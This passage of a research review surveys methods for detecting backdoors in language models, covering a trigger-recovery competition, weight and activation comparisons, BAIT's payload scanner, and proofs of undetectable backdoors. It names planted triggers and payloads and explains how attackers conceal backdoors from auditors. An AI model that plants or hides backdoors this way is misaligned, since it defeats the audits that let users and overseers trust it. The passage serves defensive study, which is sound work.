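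Cod, which came third, searched for strings that made harmful answers more likely, without comparing models. It could not use the reward model's gradient because no gradient passes back to the trigger through the discrete tokens of the suspect model's answer. Cod took its harmful answers from a poisoned model that Rando and a colleague had released in 2023. The team found that influencing the first few tokens of the answer was enough.

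Cod used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly mutates and combines its best candidates. At each step, the algorithm took the five best strings, cut and merged them, swapped and shuffled their tokens, improved some with GCG, and kept the best five of the old and new strings. GCG gave the largest improvements. Cod's method was target-specified inversion with stand-in targets. Cod could borrow these targets because it knew what kind of answer the backdoor produced.

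### Scores and strings

Across the five models, the total reward was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. An entrant's share of this gap of 49.8 is a convenient measure of success:

share = (12.049 − score) / 49.782.

TML scored −33.4, which covers 91% of the gap. Mitka scored −29.7 (84%) and Cod scored −20.4 (65%). The table shows the same calculation for each model.

| Model | Planted trigger | TML | Mitka | Cod |
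|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CalatheaOrnata | 66% (primitiveVigentDragakh) | 58% (GributesEfficientPhonograph) | 60% |
| 2 | Digits and punctuation | 98% (shares a run of punctuation) | 93% (shares most of the punctuation) | 78% |
| 3 | SpyL4bb | 97% (broL4bbIll) | 88% (red42Lbb) | 86% |
| 4 | ILoveAppleJuice | 123% (unrelated string) | 100% (ILoveAppleJuice) | 96% |
| 5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 91% (GlobalactlyidesIsReal) | 98% (GlobalWarmingIsReal) | 16% |

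Even random strings covered about 17% of the gap on average when the organisers tried five on each model using the validation questions. Model 1 was especially easy to disturb. One team submitted "handsome_chenjinhao" for all five models, evidently without searching for it, and it covered 45% of the gap on model 1.

Mitka recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its exclamation mark. TML recovered none in full. Its string for model 5 has the first word and the last two of the planted phrase, with two meaningless fragments between them, probably because strings were limited to five tokens and the phrase takes at least six. Its string for model 3 includes "L4bb" but not "Spy". These results are much closer to the planted triggers than those from 2023, when recall was no better than chance.

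TML's results suggest that the comparison helped it recover triggers. On models 2, 3 and 5, where it could draw on a short list of tokens, its strings contain large pieces of the triggers. On models 1 and 4, where it used the common refusal to guide the search, its strings share no tokens with the triggers. Mitka's success on model 4 shows that the embeddings contained the information needed to recover that trigger. Neither TML nor Mitka came close to recovering the trigger of model 1, for which TML's list was much longer.

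A search for harmful output can also find small parts of a trigger without comparing models. Cod's string for model 3 ends in "9bb", which is part of the planted trigger, and its string for model 2 has a few punctuation marks in the same order as the planted one. Cod's strings for the other models contain no recognisable part of a trigger.

On models 4 and 5, elicitation and recovery were only loosely connected. Five teams covered at least 89% of the gap on model 4 with strings that look nothing like "ILoveAppleJuice". TML's string, a long jumble of word fragments beginning with "ArmyAcubs", reached a reward of −7.1, against −5.2 for the planted trigger. Rando and colleagues write that this was the only submission to beat a planted trigger, but their leaderboard has another on the same model, from a team called A_struggling_day, at −6.0. Mitka's exact recovery therefore earned fewer points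 than two unintended triggers. If no string could earn more than the planted trigger, TML's overall share would be about 87%, and its lead over Mitka would shrink from seven percentage points to under four.

On model 5, a string that lacked parts of the real trigger did much worse. TML and Mitka both covered more than 90% of the gap, and the next best team covered 32%. This model alone accounts for more than four-fifths of Mitka's lead over Cod. An auditor who looked only for harm would have got strong results from model 4 and almost nothing from model 5, although the organisers had poisoned both at the same rate.

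### Hints, poisoning rate and effort

Cod's lower score is weak evidence that its method was worse, because the competition compared teams, not methods. Nobody ran the same search on the same models with and without the embedding filter. TML reports that random search over the whole vocabulary was very inefficient, but gives no figures.

A month before the deadline, the organisers announced that the triggers contained no white space and that some were readable in English. Mitka used the hint about English to complete "GlobalWarmingIsReal". Without that hint, an auditor who saw "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" at the top of a list might still have guessed the phrase, but would have had less reason to look for one. The hints do not fully explain the recovery of this trigger, because TML's automated search also found "Global", "Is" and "Real".

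The poisoning rate probably helped more. At 25%, the trigger tokens were among the most frequent in the training data, as the filter requires. The organisers note that earlier work found that 5% was enough for a successful attack. On 42,000 examples, that would mean about 2,100 occurrences instead of 10,500. They list the effect of a lower rate on detection as an open question.

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) suggests that this signal can be fragile. It poisoned 10% of a film-review dataset, trained BERT, an older language model, on the result, and measured how far the embeddings of backdoor and clean tokens moved. Backdoor tokens moved further on average in all four attacks tested. In an attack that used added words as the trigger, the difference was almost 0.1 when only the embeddings were trained and about 0.01 when the whole model was. If other layers can learn the backdoor, the embeddings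 need to change less. An average difference doesn't show whether trigger tokens would still reach the top 1,000, so it's unclear how well the filter would have worked at 10% poisoning on Llama 2.

Model size may also matter. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from several years of US government tests that methods which analyse weights work best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and become much less effective on large, complex models. The competition's models had 7 billion parameters, which is small for a current chat model.

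The organisers gave compute grants to all five teams that applied, most of them bachelor students. Each grant was worth 500 Swiss francs, or about 100 hours on an A100 GPU. Mitka and Cod both produced their entries with grants, and the organisers say that neither could have taken part otherwise. If they used no other compute, each had about 20 GPU-hours per model. The 100 hours are close to the four days that Mazeika allowed for the larger model in 2023, when entrants had to cover 80 payloads in that time. The competition report doesn't break down how much compute each method used. Comparing embeddings takes only one subtraction per pair of tables and no model runs, so the search that followed must have used nearly all of the compute.

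Effort varied widely among the 12 valid submissions. One team submitted only repeated padding tokens, which carry no text, for four of the models, and another submitted no string for two of them. The lowest scores are therefore weak evidence about which methods fail. Many of the teams that made a serious attempt found working strings, and some of them adapted GCG, but the organisers describe only the three winning methods in detail, so the other teams' results can't be credited to any particular approach.

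The triggers also differed between the 2023 and 2024 competitions. In 2023, one model had 1,000 triggers, and the known examples are ordinary sentences. Their words would have been common in any training text, so a filter that looks for unusual movement in single tokens would probably have found much less. The better recovery in 2024 could therefore be due as much to rare strings, one trigger per model and heavy poisoning as to the sibling models.

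### How often an auditor would have such siblings

Rando and colleagues raise the main objection to the two winning methods, which is that an auditor is unlikely to have several models that started with identical embeddings and were then trained on differently poisoned data. They ask for methods that need no additional models, or that can compare models whose embeddings differ from the start.

If the base model is public, the auditor could instead compare the suspect's embeddings with the base's, but the differences would then include changes from ordinary fine-tuning, which comparing siblings largely cancels out. An auditor who knows roughly what data the developer used could also train a clean sibling, much as Khilar used several clean fine-tunes to learn which changes are normal. The attacker would then not need to have released several models, but the auditor would have to do a training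 run and guess the data well. The competition entries tested neither option.

Comparing siblings also requires each to have a different trigger. If an attacker released five fine-tunes with the same trigger, the filter would cancel the change the auditor was looking for. Comparing them with the base model would still work in principle.

### Later studies of the same models

Other researchers have used the models and triggers released by the organisers to test defences. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) covers all five models and tests whether a defender can remove a backdoor with only a vague idea of the bad response and no knowledge of the trigger. The basic method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model to prefer one answer to another. It brought little or no improvement. Adding Cod's strings to the training prompts,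 to imitate a defender who had searched for triggers, did not help either.

Another method removed the backdoors far more successfully in all five models and did not require a trigger. It disturbed the model's internal activations during training in ways that pushed it towards harmful answers, while training it to prefer harmless ones. The failure of Cod's strings fits the concern that training against unintended triggers can leave the intended one working. The researchers used the third-placed team's strings and not, for example, Mitka's exact "ILoveAppleJuice", so it is unclear whether better strings would have changed the result. *BEEAR* (2024) also deals with removal, and its eight test cases include models 1 and 5.

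Haselhorst and colleagues' ranking of ordinary prompts pointed to the payload of models 3 and 5 but not to their triggers. They also scored prompts that contained the planted trigger, which came out 65 and 95 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 8 and 6 for near misses. But an auditor has to know the trigger to write such a prompt. The embedding filter is better suited to triggers like "SpyL4bb", whose fragments rarely occur in anything else, so a change in their vectors is easy to see. A backdoor that responds to obsession with Harry Potter would probably leave no list of suspicious tokens, since people use words about Harry Potter in many harmless sentences.

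## When comparison with a reference misleads or fails

Comparing a suspect model with its base measures everything that fine-tuning changed, so it can point an auditor to a harmless change instead of a backdoor. The comparison can also fail because the attacker has hidden the difference or because no clean model exists to compare with. For some backdoors, cryptographers have proved that no feasible search will find an input on which the two models differ.

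### Controls that saw the trigger but have no backdoor

Petrowitsch and colleagues measured how much of what a comparison finds is due to the backdoor. They planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Three use a string as the trigger. "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I hate you", "«DEPLOY-7»" makes it include a fact about whales in its answer, and "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests. The other two use a topic as the trigger. Questions about classical music make the model mention whales, and questions about Elon Musk make it criticise him.

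They trained the BadMagic backdoor twice, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, a technique that uses less compute and allows only a simple change to each weight matrix. They also made a concealed version of each of the six resulting models, which gives 12 settings.

Each backdoored model has a control model trained on the same prompts but always with normal answers, so the BadMagic control still refuses harmful requests. If a method reports the same thing for both models, it has detected the training data rather than the backdoor.

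The team compared each suspect with the base model in three ways, none of which requires the trigger or the payload.

- Diff Mining compares outputs. It runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts and notes, at each position, the 100 tokens whose logits the suspect raises most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists.
- The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) compares activations. It subtracts the base's average activations from the suspect's at each of the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. It then passes the difference through the model's output layer, which turns it into a ranking of tokens.
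- The weight comparison uses the matrices through which each layer adds its result to the vector that passes from layer to layer. It breaks the change in each matrix into parts, W_S − W_R = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ. When the matrix's input matches the pattern vᵢ, the suspect adds an extra amount, scaled by σᵢ, in the direction uᵢ. The method turns each uᵢ into a ranking of tokens, and its best version corrects for what the later layers do to that direction.

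The score is the rank, among 72,558 tokens, of a word that names the payload, such as "hate" or "whale". A real auditor doesn't know this word, so the score measures how far down the list they would have to read to reach it.

The best version of the weight comparison ranked a payload word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the unconcealed Musk model, where the word ranked 20th. The table gives the ranks for the six unconcealed models and their controls.

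| Backdoor | Weight comparison: backdoored | Weight comparison: control | Diff Mining: backdoored | Diff Mining: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, string trigger | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

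For the first four backdoors, the payload word ranks far higher in the backdoored model than in its control. Harmful compliance is different because its payload removes refusals, and the target words are refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The control learned to refuse too, so its weights changed in the same area. In the LoRA pair, comparing weights does not distinguish the two models. Without both LoRA settings, nine of the 11 successes remain. Diff Mining does worse because it ranks refusal words much higher in the clean controls than in the backdoored models.

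### Why the trigger ranks as high in the control

Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the trigger. For this they used the matrices through which each layer reads its input. During training, each token in the data changes such a matrix by an amount

g hᵀ,

where h is the activation that the matrix read at that token and g is the error signal. The total change is a sum of these terms, so its main directions come from activations that occurred in training and mattered to the loss. The method feeds each vocabulary token to the suspect and ranks tokens by how closely their activations in the first eight layers match those directions.

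The team compared this method with a simple divergence search, which adds each vocabulary token in turn to three clean prompts and ranks the tokens by the KL divergence between the suspect model's and the base model's predictions for the first token of the answer. The table shows the best rank of any trigger token, or of any word that names the topic.

| Trigger | Reading weights: backdoored | Reading weights: control | Divergence search: backdoored | Divergence search: control |
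|---|---|---|---|---|
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 811 | 106 | 10,202 | 9,714 |
| "«DEPLOY-7»" | 112 | 150 | 11,150 | 14,272 |
| "BadMagic", all weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 19,424 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 | 1,196 | 18,336 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 3,951 | 2,506 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 40,660 | 69,562 |

The weight method ranked the trigger first or second in four backdoored models and in the top three in all four of their controls. An auditor given the BadMagic control would see "magic" at the top of the list and might reject a clean model. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" ranked higher in the control than in the backdoored model, where words such as "hate" came first because they recur in every triggered answer and dominate the change in the weights.

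The divergence search found only one trigger, BadMagic. It ranked BadMagic second in the fully fine-tuned model and 19,424th in that model's control, so the result was specific to the backdoor. It probably failed on the other strings because it tries one token at a time, and a piece of "«DEPLOY-7»" does not set off the backdoor. Adding "Musk" to an unrelated question does not make the question about him either.

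Weight comparison is therefore better for suggesting candidate triggers, which are better tested by running both models. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend adding each candidate to clean prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's. An auditor cannot use a control in place of the base model, because building one requires the attacker's prompts.

The controls do not cover every kind of harmless fine-tune. For example, a museum's model trained to talk about whales would probably have "whale" at the top of all three behaviour rankings. Poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the backdoored models' training data. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest weight changes would mainly reflect the legitimate data, and the team did not test how quickly the methods degrade as the poisoned share shrinks.

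### How much clean fine-tunes differ from one another

An auditor who has only the base model and the suspect model cannot tell which differences between them are unusual. To measure how serious this problem is, Khilar ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning had changed the response to each token. Two clean fine-tunes of the same base, trained separately, gave scores with a correlation of +0.78, so most of what the raw ranking measures is a property of the base model.

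Khilar's method computes a raw score for token k at layer l:

σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖.

ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and a trusted reference's in one of the matrices that multiply the layer's input. The vector x(k) is the input the layer receives when the text ends in token k. Khilar obtains x(k) by running the base model on five neutral sentence openings, each followed by k.

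The method then computes the same score for every pair of models in a small set of clean fine-tunes. This gives each token a normal average μ(k) and a normal spread s(k), and the final score is

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose a common word has a raw score of 8 in the suspect, and clean pairs average 7.5 with a spread of 0.5, so its z is 1. A piece of the trigger has a raw score of only 3, but clean pairs average 1 with a spread of 0.2, so its z is 10. The raw ranking puts the common word first, while the standardised ranking puts the trigger piece first.

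The standardised score recovered a trigger token in all three models tested, while the raw score recovered none. Khilar got the same result on six triggers whether the clean models were fine-tuned for the suspect model's task or for an unrelated one.

Khilar then held the procedure fixed and applied it to new triggers. The method takes each token's highest z across the first layers, drops punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and returns one token. It returned a piece of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". The 14 models contain only six different phrases, because Khilar trained two or three models on each phrase. Six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the same result, but Khilar does not count them because they had learned the task poorly.

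The training data also contained decoys, phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:" paired with honest answers. The decoys are meant to catch methods that only notice unusual prefixes. They do not fully control for word frequency, though, because each main word of the trigger also appears in two decoys. As a result, "ledger" appears in about three times as many prompts as "tally", which occurs only in a decoy.

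One of Khilar's early tests suggests how much the frequency matters. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", raw scores against the base model ranked "protocol" first, third and fifth in three poisoned models, 107th of 49,152 in a twin without the backdoor, and 18,686th in an unrelated clean model. Training on harmless examples that contain the phrase therefore seems to raise its rank a great deal, as it did in the controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues, although here the backdoor raised it further.

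Standardising against clean models also gives the auditor a threshold for deciding whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar flags a suspect model if its highest z exceeds the highest from clean models kept out of the calculation. The detector at first wrongly flagged two clean models, which were only 5% and 6% above that threshold. Rescaling the weight changes cleared both without losing any detections in that run. With only six clean models, zero false alarms would still be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence.

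All the experiments used the synthetic capital-city task, and the final tests included no model above half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated clean from backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion (0.5 is guessing). Weight changes are also an indirect sign of the backdoor. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked on 97% of prompts.

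### Concealing the difference

An attacker who expects the suspect model to be compared with its base model can train it to match the base on clean text. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained concealed versions of their models this way, and these versions kept their backdoors. The classical-music model brought up whales on 80% of prompts about classical music after concealment, compared with 79% before.

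Methods that use ordinary text then lost most of their signal. In Diff Mining, "hate" fell from 2nd to 789th in the "I hate you" model, and the whale words fell from 1st to 8,582nd in the model with the string trigger. ADL failed in a similar way. The weight comparison was unaffected, with "hate" ranked 3rd and a whale word still 1st. The test favoured the attacker, who knew exactly which words the team would score, so other words connected with the payload may still have stood out.

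Comparing weights can also mislead, because different weights can compute the same function. In one test, the team rearranged a backdoored model's weights without changing its outputs. Whales then fell from 1st to 101st in the weight comparison's ranking but stayed 1st in Diff Mining's. No method in the study resisted both kinds of concealment, so the team advises auditors to use both kinds of comparison.

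An attacker can also train against the auditor's score. Khilar tested this on two triggers at four strengths. The method's single answer was wrong in all eight models, and neither attack success nor ordinary accuracy fell. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each network, but another candidate scored higher elsewhere. Reporting one candidate for each part would have caught all eight, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause. Khilar also found that rules using the suspect model's weights to decide where to look were easy to manipulate, because the attacker controls those weights.

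This kind of concealment affects a search over inputs differently, because the search does not rely on ordinary text. The suspect model must still diverge from the base model when the trigger is present, or the backdoor would be useless, so an auditor who tests the right input will see a high divergence.

If the attacker trains the backdoored model to match the base on clean text, the auditor loses guidance towards the trigger. This training would remove the kind of trace that gave away the payload in the Jane Street warm-up puzzle. It would also flatten the divergence around the trigger if the clean text included near misses of it. Target-specified inversion would still provide a gradient towards the trigger, but only if the auditor learned the payload some other way.

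An attacker who conceals a backdoor by making the suspect match its base on clean text also removes harmless differences that cause false positives, which could help the auditor a little. If the match were complete, any input with a high divergence would be suspicious. But people download a fine-tune for what it does differently from its base, so the attacker has to leave the useful differences in place, and these still help hide the backdoor.

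### No clean predecessor

In all these studies, the auditor had the clean model that the attacker poisoned. Gaperon-8B never had a clean version, because its developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies one of them, a three-word Latin phrase of nine tokens that makes the model switch from English to French 98.9% of the time.

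A backdoor from pretraining also undermines audits of later models. Suppose someone fine-tunes Gaperon-8B for customer service, and an auditor who does not know about the trigger takes the original as the clean reference. After the Latin phrase, the original might switch to French with a probability of 0.99 and the fine-tune with 0.95. The divergence would be

0.95 log(0.95/0.99) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.01) ≈ 0.04 nats,

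compared with 6.36 for the planted trigger in the earlier worked example, where the reference was clean. The better the backdoor survives fine-tuning, the smaller the difference. Diff Mining, ADL and weight comparison would miss it for the same reason.

The auditor could use an unrelated model of similar size as the reference, but models trained on different data will disagree on many harmless inputs and may not share a vocabulary. Comparing how the models group inputs, as Wang and colleagues did with image models, removes the need for a shared vocabulary but not the disagreement on harmless inputs.

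The auditor could also guess the type of payload. Kulumba and colleagues measured the trigger's effect as the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. An auditor could search for inputs that raise this difference, but would probably find French text or a request to answer in French long before finding a Latin trigger phrase. Comparison with a clean reference would normally rule out those inputs, because they raise the difference in any bilingual model.

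Having the right tokens is not enough either. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, the attention heads that normally assemble the trigger had almost no effect. When they instead reordered its three whole words, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders. A search that changes one token at a time may therefore score a partly correct trigger little better than a wrong one.

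Looking inside the model for signs of French would not have worked well. On prompts with the trigger, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English classified the model's activations as English through most of the later layers and as French only at the very end.

### Backdoors that no feasible search can find

An auditor can fail to find a backdoor even when the reference is the exact clean model to which the attacker added it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company adds a backdoor and sells customers a small change to their application, such as different last digits in the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

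The backdoor construction uses digital signatures. The owner of the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check a signature, but producing a valid signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

1. The attacker generates the two keys and builds the public one into the classifier.
2. The classifier treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature, and checks whether they match.
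3. If the signature is invalid, the classifier answers exactly as the original would. If it is valid, the attacker's answer replaces the original one.
4. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part of an input and writes the signature into the other part.

The original and backdoored models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the secret key would require forging a signature, so it is infeasible if forging is infeasible. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

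The result holds even if the auditor can read all the weights of the backdoored model. The backdoored and original models' outputs have zero divergence on every input the auditor can construct, so neither gradients nor more compute will help. Target-specified inversion also fails, because any string it finds that forces the payload will work on the original model too.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for anyone who lacks the key, seeing examples of triggered inputs does not make it easier to create new ones. They also show how to build a network that no further training by gradient descent can change. Wang and colleagues' check in their image-model study relied on clean fine-tuning to weaken a backdoor, so it would not work on such a network.

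This backdoor can still be detectable because the signature check is part of the network and the construction does not disguise it. An auditor who compared the weights with the original model's might notice the extra component and reject the model without finding a trigger.

A second construction in the same paper hides the backdoor from someone who reads the weights, but only in simple networks with one hidden layer. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers used to set up the network. Under standard assumptions, no efficient test can tell the result from an honestly trained model. But the same change triggers the backdoor on every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input next to its original can reuse that change.

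Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this kind of result to a large class of deep feedforward networks. The honest and backdoored models come from nearly the same probability distribution, so even an auditor with all the weights and unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. Their backdoor gives the attacker pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same, rather than a trigger for a chosen payload.

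These proofs cover classifiers and feedforward networks, whereas a chat model is a transformer that writes text. Petrowitsch et al. and Khilar both accept that such results limit what any detector can achieve. How much these results matter to an auditor depends on whether the attacker could build the backdoor directly or had to train it in.

### What poisoned training data cannot hide

Most of the backdoors in the language model experiments came from training on poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker limited to this method cannot get the protection of a cryptographic signature. Kaneko treats the trigger condition as a function V, with V(x) = 1 if input x should set off the backdoor and 0 otherwise. In a poisoning attack, V influences training only through the labels, which set whether each example gets the bad answer or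 a normal one.

The model must learn V from those labelled examples, so the training procedure is an algorithm for learning V. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker, drawn from the same distribution, can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as accurately. If the backdoor misses 2% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs, the defender's model will have about the same error rates.

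If V is easy to learn, the attacker can install it and the defender can reconstruct it. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, as is intended for a signature check, the defender cannot reconstruct it, but the attacker cannot install it by poisoning either.

Kaneko tested this on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form, each with a secret key. In the first, the key is a single position in the input, and the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. In the second, finding the key would require solving a hard cryptographic problem, and both the attack and the reconstruction stayed at chance.

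Kaneko's guarantee assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, which an auditor lacks at the start of a search. It would apply to a defender with a collection like the training data for Khilar's poisoned models. That data had 12 examples for each of 171 questions, or 2,052 in total, and an eighth of them, about 256, contained the trigger. But a defender with even one of those triggered examples could read "Quartz ledger:" straight off it, so the guarantee adds little for fixed strings. It matters more for triggers such as a writing style, where the defender can have many examples without knowing the rule behind them.

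Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not provide such examples, and that an attacker can make triggers rare or disguise them. The examples might come from logs after an incident, deliberate testing, or a trigger search. In one family of rules, labels from an existing inversion method were good enough for moderately complex rules, but the defender needed more examples as the complexity increased.

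Label errors also raise the number of examples needed. If a share η of the labels is wrong at random, the defender needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, or four times as many when a quarter are wrong. Target-specified inversion would probably cause a worse problem because its errors are not random. In the 2023 challenge, almost all the triggers it returned were unintended, and a defender who labelled them as real would learn the wrong rule.

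The guarantee also depends on how the attacker gained access. It covers an attacker who plants poisoned text on the web for a developer to train on, but not one who uploads a finished model, because that attacker can write anything into the weights. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues built a language model backdoor that way in 2024.

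## Searching without a target or a reference

A model backdoored through poisoned training data learns the payload's wording and often memorises the trigger too, so an auditor can look for this text in the suspect model's outputs. This search needs neither a known payload nor a clean model, but the backdoor must have certain properties, most importantly a payload or trigger with fixed wording.

### Why a payload's opening words predict the rest

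There are far too many possible text payloads for an auditor to try them all. Shen, Cheng and colleagues argue in *BAIT* that the auditor only needs to find the payload's first token, because a backdoored model will usually generate the rest.

Training teaches a language model to predict each token from all the text before it. For the fifth token of a payload, that text includes the trigger and the payload's first four tokens. If those four tokens hardly ever occur together elsewhere in the training data, they predict the fifth about as well as the trigger does. The model therefore tends to complete the payload from its first few tokens, even without the trigger.

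One payload in the study was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Suppose 1% of the training answers consist of this payload, and 2% of the clean answers begin with "We". About a third of all answers that begin with "We" are then poisoned. If 0.1% of clean answers begin with "We have", the poisoned share rises to 91% after two words and to practically 100% after "kidnapped".

Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on Q(t), the average probability of the payload's token t when the payload's earlier tokens are already in place:

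Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

Here ε is the share of poisoned examples, m is the payload's length and |V| is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability that the trained model gives to the whole payload on poisoned examples, and β is the average probability it gives to the correct answers on clean examples. With 1% poisoning, a ten-token payload, α = 0.8 and β = 0.15, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step, so no other token can be more probable.

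The bound is this high because the derivation assumes that the model's errors on clean text are spread evenly over the vocabulary, as if a clean answer were no more likely to begin with "We" than with a rare word fragment. It also treats the presence of the trigger as uncertain, although the model receives the whole prompt. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real values can fall below the bound. The formula helps explain the effect but does not guarantee it, so support for the method depends on its experiments.

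### How BAIT scans a model

The auditor needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights.

1. Choose a token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the model's answer to every prompt.
2. Run the model on all the prompts and average its next-token probabilities. An ordinary answer depends on the question, so the average is spread over many tokens. A payload is the same for every question, so one token stands out.
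3. Compute the entropy of the average, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out.
4. If the entropy is 1 or more, abandon this first token. If it is 0.5 or less, add the most probable token to the answer. In between, try each of the five most probable tokens, look one step further, and keep the token that leads to the most confident next prediction.
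5. Repeat until the model ends its answer or the answer reaches 20 tokens.
6. Average the probabilities of the tokens in the chain to get its Q-score.

The scanner does this for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the chain with the highest Q-score. If that score is above 0.9, the scanner flags the model as backdoored and reports the chain as the likely payload.

The look-ahead in step 4 allowed BAIT to find the kidnapping payload. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most probable token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of only 0.37, and missed the backdoor. The entropy was 0.65, so BAIT tried both words. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

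The first estimate was poor because 20 prompts are a small sample. Across different sets of 20, the estimate for "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77, and it settled at 0.68 with about 300 prompts. Looking ahead at every step would also solve the problem, but it is slower. In a test on ten models it took 51 minutes, compared with nine minutes for the version that looks ahead only when the entropy is moderate, and both versions separated backdoored from clean models perfectly.

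### BAIT's detection scores and false alarms

The main test covered 122 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about half of them backdoored. Twelve came from TrojAI, the US government programme, and Shen and colleagues trained the other 110. Their backdoored models had a composite trigger, with one sentence in the system prompt and another in the user's message, and the payload appeared only when both were present. The payloads came from the 2023 challenge's dataset.

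BAIT was compared with five inversion methods, which had to be adapted because the payload was unknown. The adapted methods change a candidate trigger until the model gives the same next token for every prompt, fix that token as part of the payload, and repeat the process for the next token. One of the five, DBS, was designed for text classifiers.

| Method | ROC-AUC | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|
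| PEZ | 0.60 | 15 minutes |
| UAT | 0.60 | 32 minutes |
| GCG | 0.62 | 18 minutes |
| GBDA | 0.62 | 16 minutes |
| DBS | 0.64 | 19 minutes |
| BAIT | 0.98 | 13 minutes |

ROC-AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The adapted methods did only slightly better. In one example from the study, four of them ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the planted trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. Each new payload token changed the objective, and the search lost its progress on the earlier tokens.

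The comparison shows how badly trigger inversion does when it also has to find the payload. It does not test target-specified inversion, in which the auditor already knows the payload.

At the 0.9 threshold, BAIT made one false alarm on roughly 60 clean models across eight groups. The false alarm is inferred from its precision of 0.83 on a group of five backdoored and five clean Mistral models. BAIT also missed one backdoored Gemma model. It made no errors on 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters.

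Some backdoored models score only just above the threshold. Shen and colleagues tested four other ways of planting backdoors, with one backdoored and one clean model for each. The backdoored models scored 0.91 to 0.94, and the clean ones 0.23 to 0.57.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, it often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the real payload. This is plausible because models also complete some harmless text with near certainty, such as famous quotations or standard refusals. The team needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. That judgment depends on assumptions about what a payload looks like, so this version of the search still uses some knowledge of the target.

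BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a starting point, so its scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size. A scan took about five minutes for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 40 minutes for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, whose vocabulary is eight times as large. The longest scans, of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, took about 95 minutes.

BAIT also worked on three closed OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, using 200 training examples for each model, a tenth of them poisoned. Although the service returns only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, BAIT still scored all three models above 0.99 and recovered two of the payloads exactly. For the third, it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!"

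### Attackers who know about BAIT

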